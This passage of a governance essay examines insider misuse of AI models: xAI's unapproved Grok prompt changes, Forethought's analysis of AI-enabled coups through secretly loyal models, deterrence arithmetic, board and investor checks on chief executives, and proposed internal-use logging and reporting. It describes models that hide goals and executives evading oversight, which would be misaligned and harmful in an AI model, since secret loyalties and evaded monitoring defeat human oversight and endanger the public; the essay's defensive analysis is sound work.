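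All three measures prevent or detect changes rather than punish anyone. xAI may have disciplined people privately, but an employee following the news would have seen an unapproved change lead only to embarrassment and new procedures. Three months later, the company sued Xuechen Li for allegedly stealing its secrets. Three incidents at one company can't establish a pattern, and trade-secret law gave xAI a ready claim against Li that it may have lacked over a changed prompt. Still, the difference is what one would expect if developers find theft easier to punish than misuse.

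xAI could also have proved a breach more easily for the May prompt change than for the February one. The February change had got past reviewers, so the employee could say that the company had let it through. In May, bypassing the review was itself a breach, so xAI only had to establish who had done it, not why.

Babuschkin said the employee who made the February change had seen negative posts on X and thought it would help. People who alter a model to please its owner may expect thanks, even if the owner never asked for the change. A policy against unapproved changes won't deter them unless they have seen the company punish a change that flattered its owner.

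### When the person misusing the model runs the company

Company leaders can misuse a model on a much larger scale. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme possibility, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a country. Forethought thinks the people most likely to do so are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

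Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which limits what any leader can do. AI that could replace those people would remove that limit if it obeyed only one person. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons.

Forethought's third concern is hidden loyalty, for which it considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, without any other human knowing. That generation would build later ones, including systems that an army might eventually buy.

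All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and most of it also requires governments and armies to rely on that AI. Forethought points out that researchers have already built models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Those experiments show that hidden behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could keep it hidden through years of development and military testing. The required capabilities now look closer, since Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will be able to automate research as soon as early 2027.

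Forethought recommends that developers write rules forbidding their models to help with coups, and that models doing AI research refuse to insert hidden loyalties or help anyone bypass security. Independent groups would test whether the models follow those rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and their training code. Security should withstand even senior executives. Developers should also share information about their models' abilities and their use of computing power, and give several independent parties access to the models so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments would write these requirements into contracts and laws, and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

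Nearly all of these proposals make misuse harder or more visible, and few depend on punishing anyone afterwards. There is a good reason for this. Suppose a leader has a chance w of succeeding, values success at B, and would suffer a sanction S with probability q after a failure. If success removes everyone who could punish, the threat deters the leader only if

w × B < (1 − w) × q × S

If q, the chance that a failed attempt is punished, is 0.8, the harm a sanction does to the leader must equal at least 14% of the value of success when the chance of success is 10%. That figure rises to 125% when the chance is 50%, and to more than eleven times the value of success when it is 90%. No prison sentence could be that severe. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 10% reduces the necessary sanction to a ninth, so audits and shared access can make punishment a useful threat again by making success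 less likely.

Most misuse by executives would be much less dramatic, such as searching employees' chats with a model to find out who had criticised the company. Everyone who could punish the executive would still be in place afterwards. But the investigators usually report to the chief executive, who can direct them elsewhere and has a personal reason to avoid publicity as well as the ordinary ones. Hacking law offers little help, because the company that owns the computers grants authorisation, and the chief executive usually speaks for the company.

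### Who else could act

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards. But it argues that no leader can single-handedly remove government oversight, that well-designed safeguards are harder to justify removing, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Directors, investors and colleagues can also constrain a chief executive, though how much varies greatly between companies.

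According to TIME, OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 only because its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. He was back within five days. Since the company's restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the whole board, and California's attorney general has some oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Anthropic has a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But investors can reportedly remove the trust's members by a supermajority vote, according to Governance Intelligence. That power could help if the trust protected a bad chief executive, but it could do harm if investors used it to stop the trust from dismissing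 a profitable one.

At xAI, Elon Musk holds nearly all of this power. The company belongs to SpaceX, which told investors before its planned share offering that only holders of its Class B shares could remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He would control those shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected on behalf of public pension investors in New York and California, and calculated that he would have about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. Other investors couldn't outvote him if they disliked how he used a model, though they could sell their shares.

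Colleagues may be a better check on leaders than directors are, for now. A leader who wanted a model with hidden loyalties would need engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a regulator. But staff don't always oppose their leaders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring Altman back. Leaders can also fire objectors. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Devin Kim's allegation that xAI fired him after he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety. Colleagues also become a weaker check as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

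Governments can search offices and prosecute, and they have already helped to preserve one check on a developer. When OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control, critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, the nonprofit's chairman abandoned the plan under outside pressure, as Future of Life Institute (2026) recounts. But officials can also protect an offender, as Trump did when he pardoned Anthony Levandowski. A head of state who wanted to misuse AI might be the developer's partner, and the threat of federal prosecution would then be a very weak deterrent.

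These checks are most credible while a leader still needs other people's labour, money and permission. If a board waits for proof of a serious plot, the leader may no longer depend on others by the time it acts. The board therefore has to be willing to act on smaller breaches, such as an executive exempting their own account from logging.

### Records that would make misuse provable

Developers disclose little about how their staff use unreleased models, which limits what directors and regulators can act on. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report on the risks of internal use. It would assess the means, motive and opportunity for harm both by insiders and by AI systems acting on their own.

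For insiders, the proposed evidence includes:

- how many people can query each restricted model, retrain it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with fewer safety filters
- whether the developer logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual patterns
- which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval
- every violation of security rules, whether or not anyone established bad intent
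- how many people the developer flagged as possible risks, and how it reviews and responds to such cases
- any security breaches, and how the developer handled them.

The fourth item is especially useful against misuse because the developer can record a violation without proving a motive. The last two would help a regulator judge whether the developer carries out its threats. Delaney and colleagues also count strong deterrence as evidence that a developer is safe, but they don't ask for a list of the sanctions it has imposed. With that list, a regulator could compare the announced penalties with the actual ones.

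Developers would send the information about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since the details could help someone planning a breach. But monitoring doesn't deter staff who don't know about it. A developer could tell its staff that it logs every session, including executives' sessions, and keep only its review methods confidential.

A developer would update its report every three months, and within 14 days if a change or a serious incident undermined its case for safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to describe their plans for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans. Signatories of the EU code agree to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures. Neither the two laws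 nor the code requires as much detail about insiders as this report would.

These records would establish who used a model and what they did. To help establish why, a developer could also require staff to write down their reason for using a restricted model before each session and have a colleague approve it. Suppose one session in 100 is improper, and that a suspicious-looking request appears in 90% of improper sessions and 30% of proper ones. Such a request alone raises the chance that a session is improper to only about 3%. If the session fails to match its stated purpose in 60% of improper cases and 1% of proper ones, a mismatch alone raises the chance to about 38%. The two signs together raise it to about 65% if they are independent. A 65% chance is still too low to justify a severe penalty. But the developer could treat giving a false purpose as a breach in itself, and punish it without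 establishing what the person really wanted.

Reports are less reliable when the suspect is the chief executive, because the chief executive's own staff write them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to explain any evidence they leave out, because a regulator otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. They also acknowledge that reporting can't replace technical safeguards, and that its usefulness is limited by the regulator's ability to assess the reports.

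The board could have the company's systems send a copy of every executive's access log directly to an outside auditor, under a contract that the chief executive can't end. If an entry in the auditor's copy were later missing from the company's log, the board would have grounds to dismiss whoever removed it, even if nobody could prove what the logged session was for.
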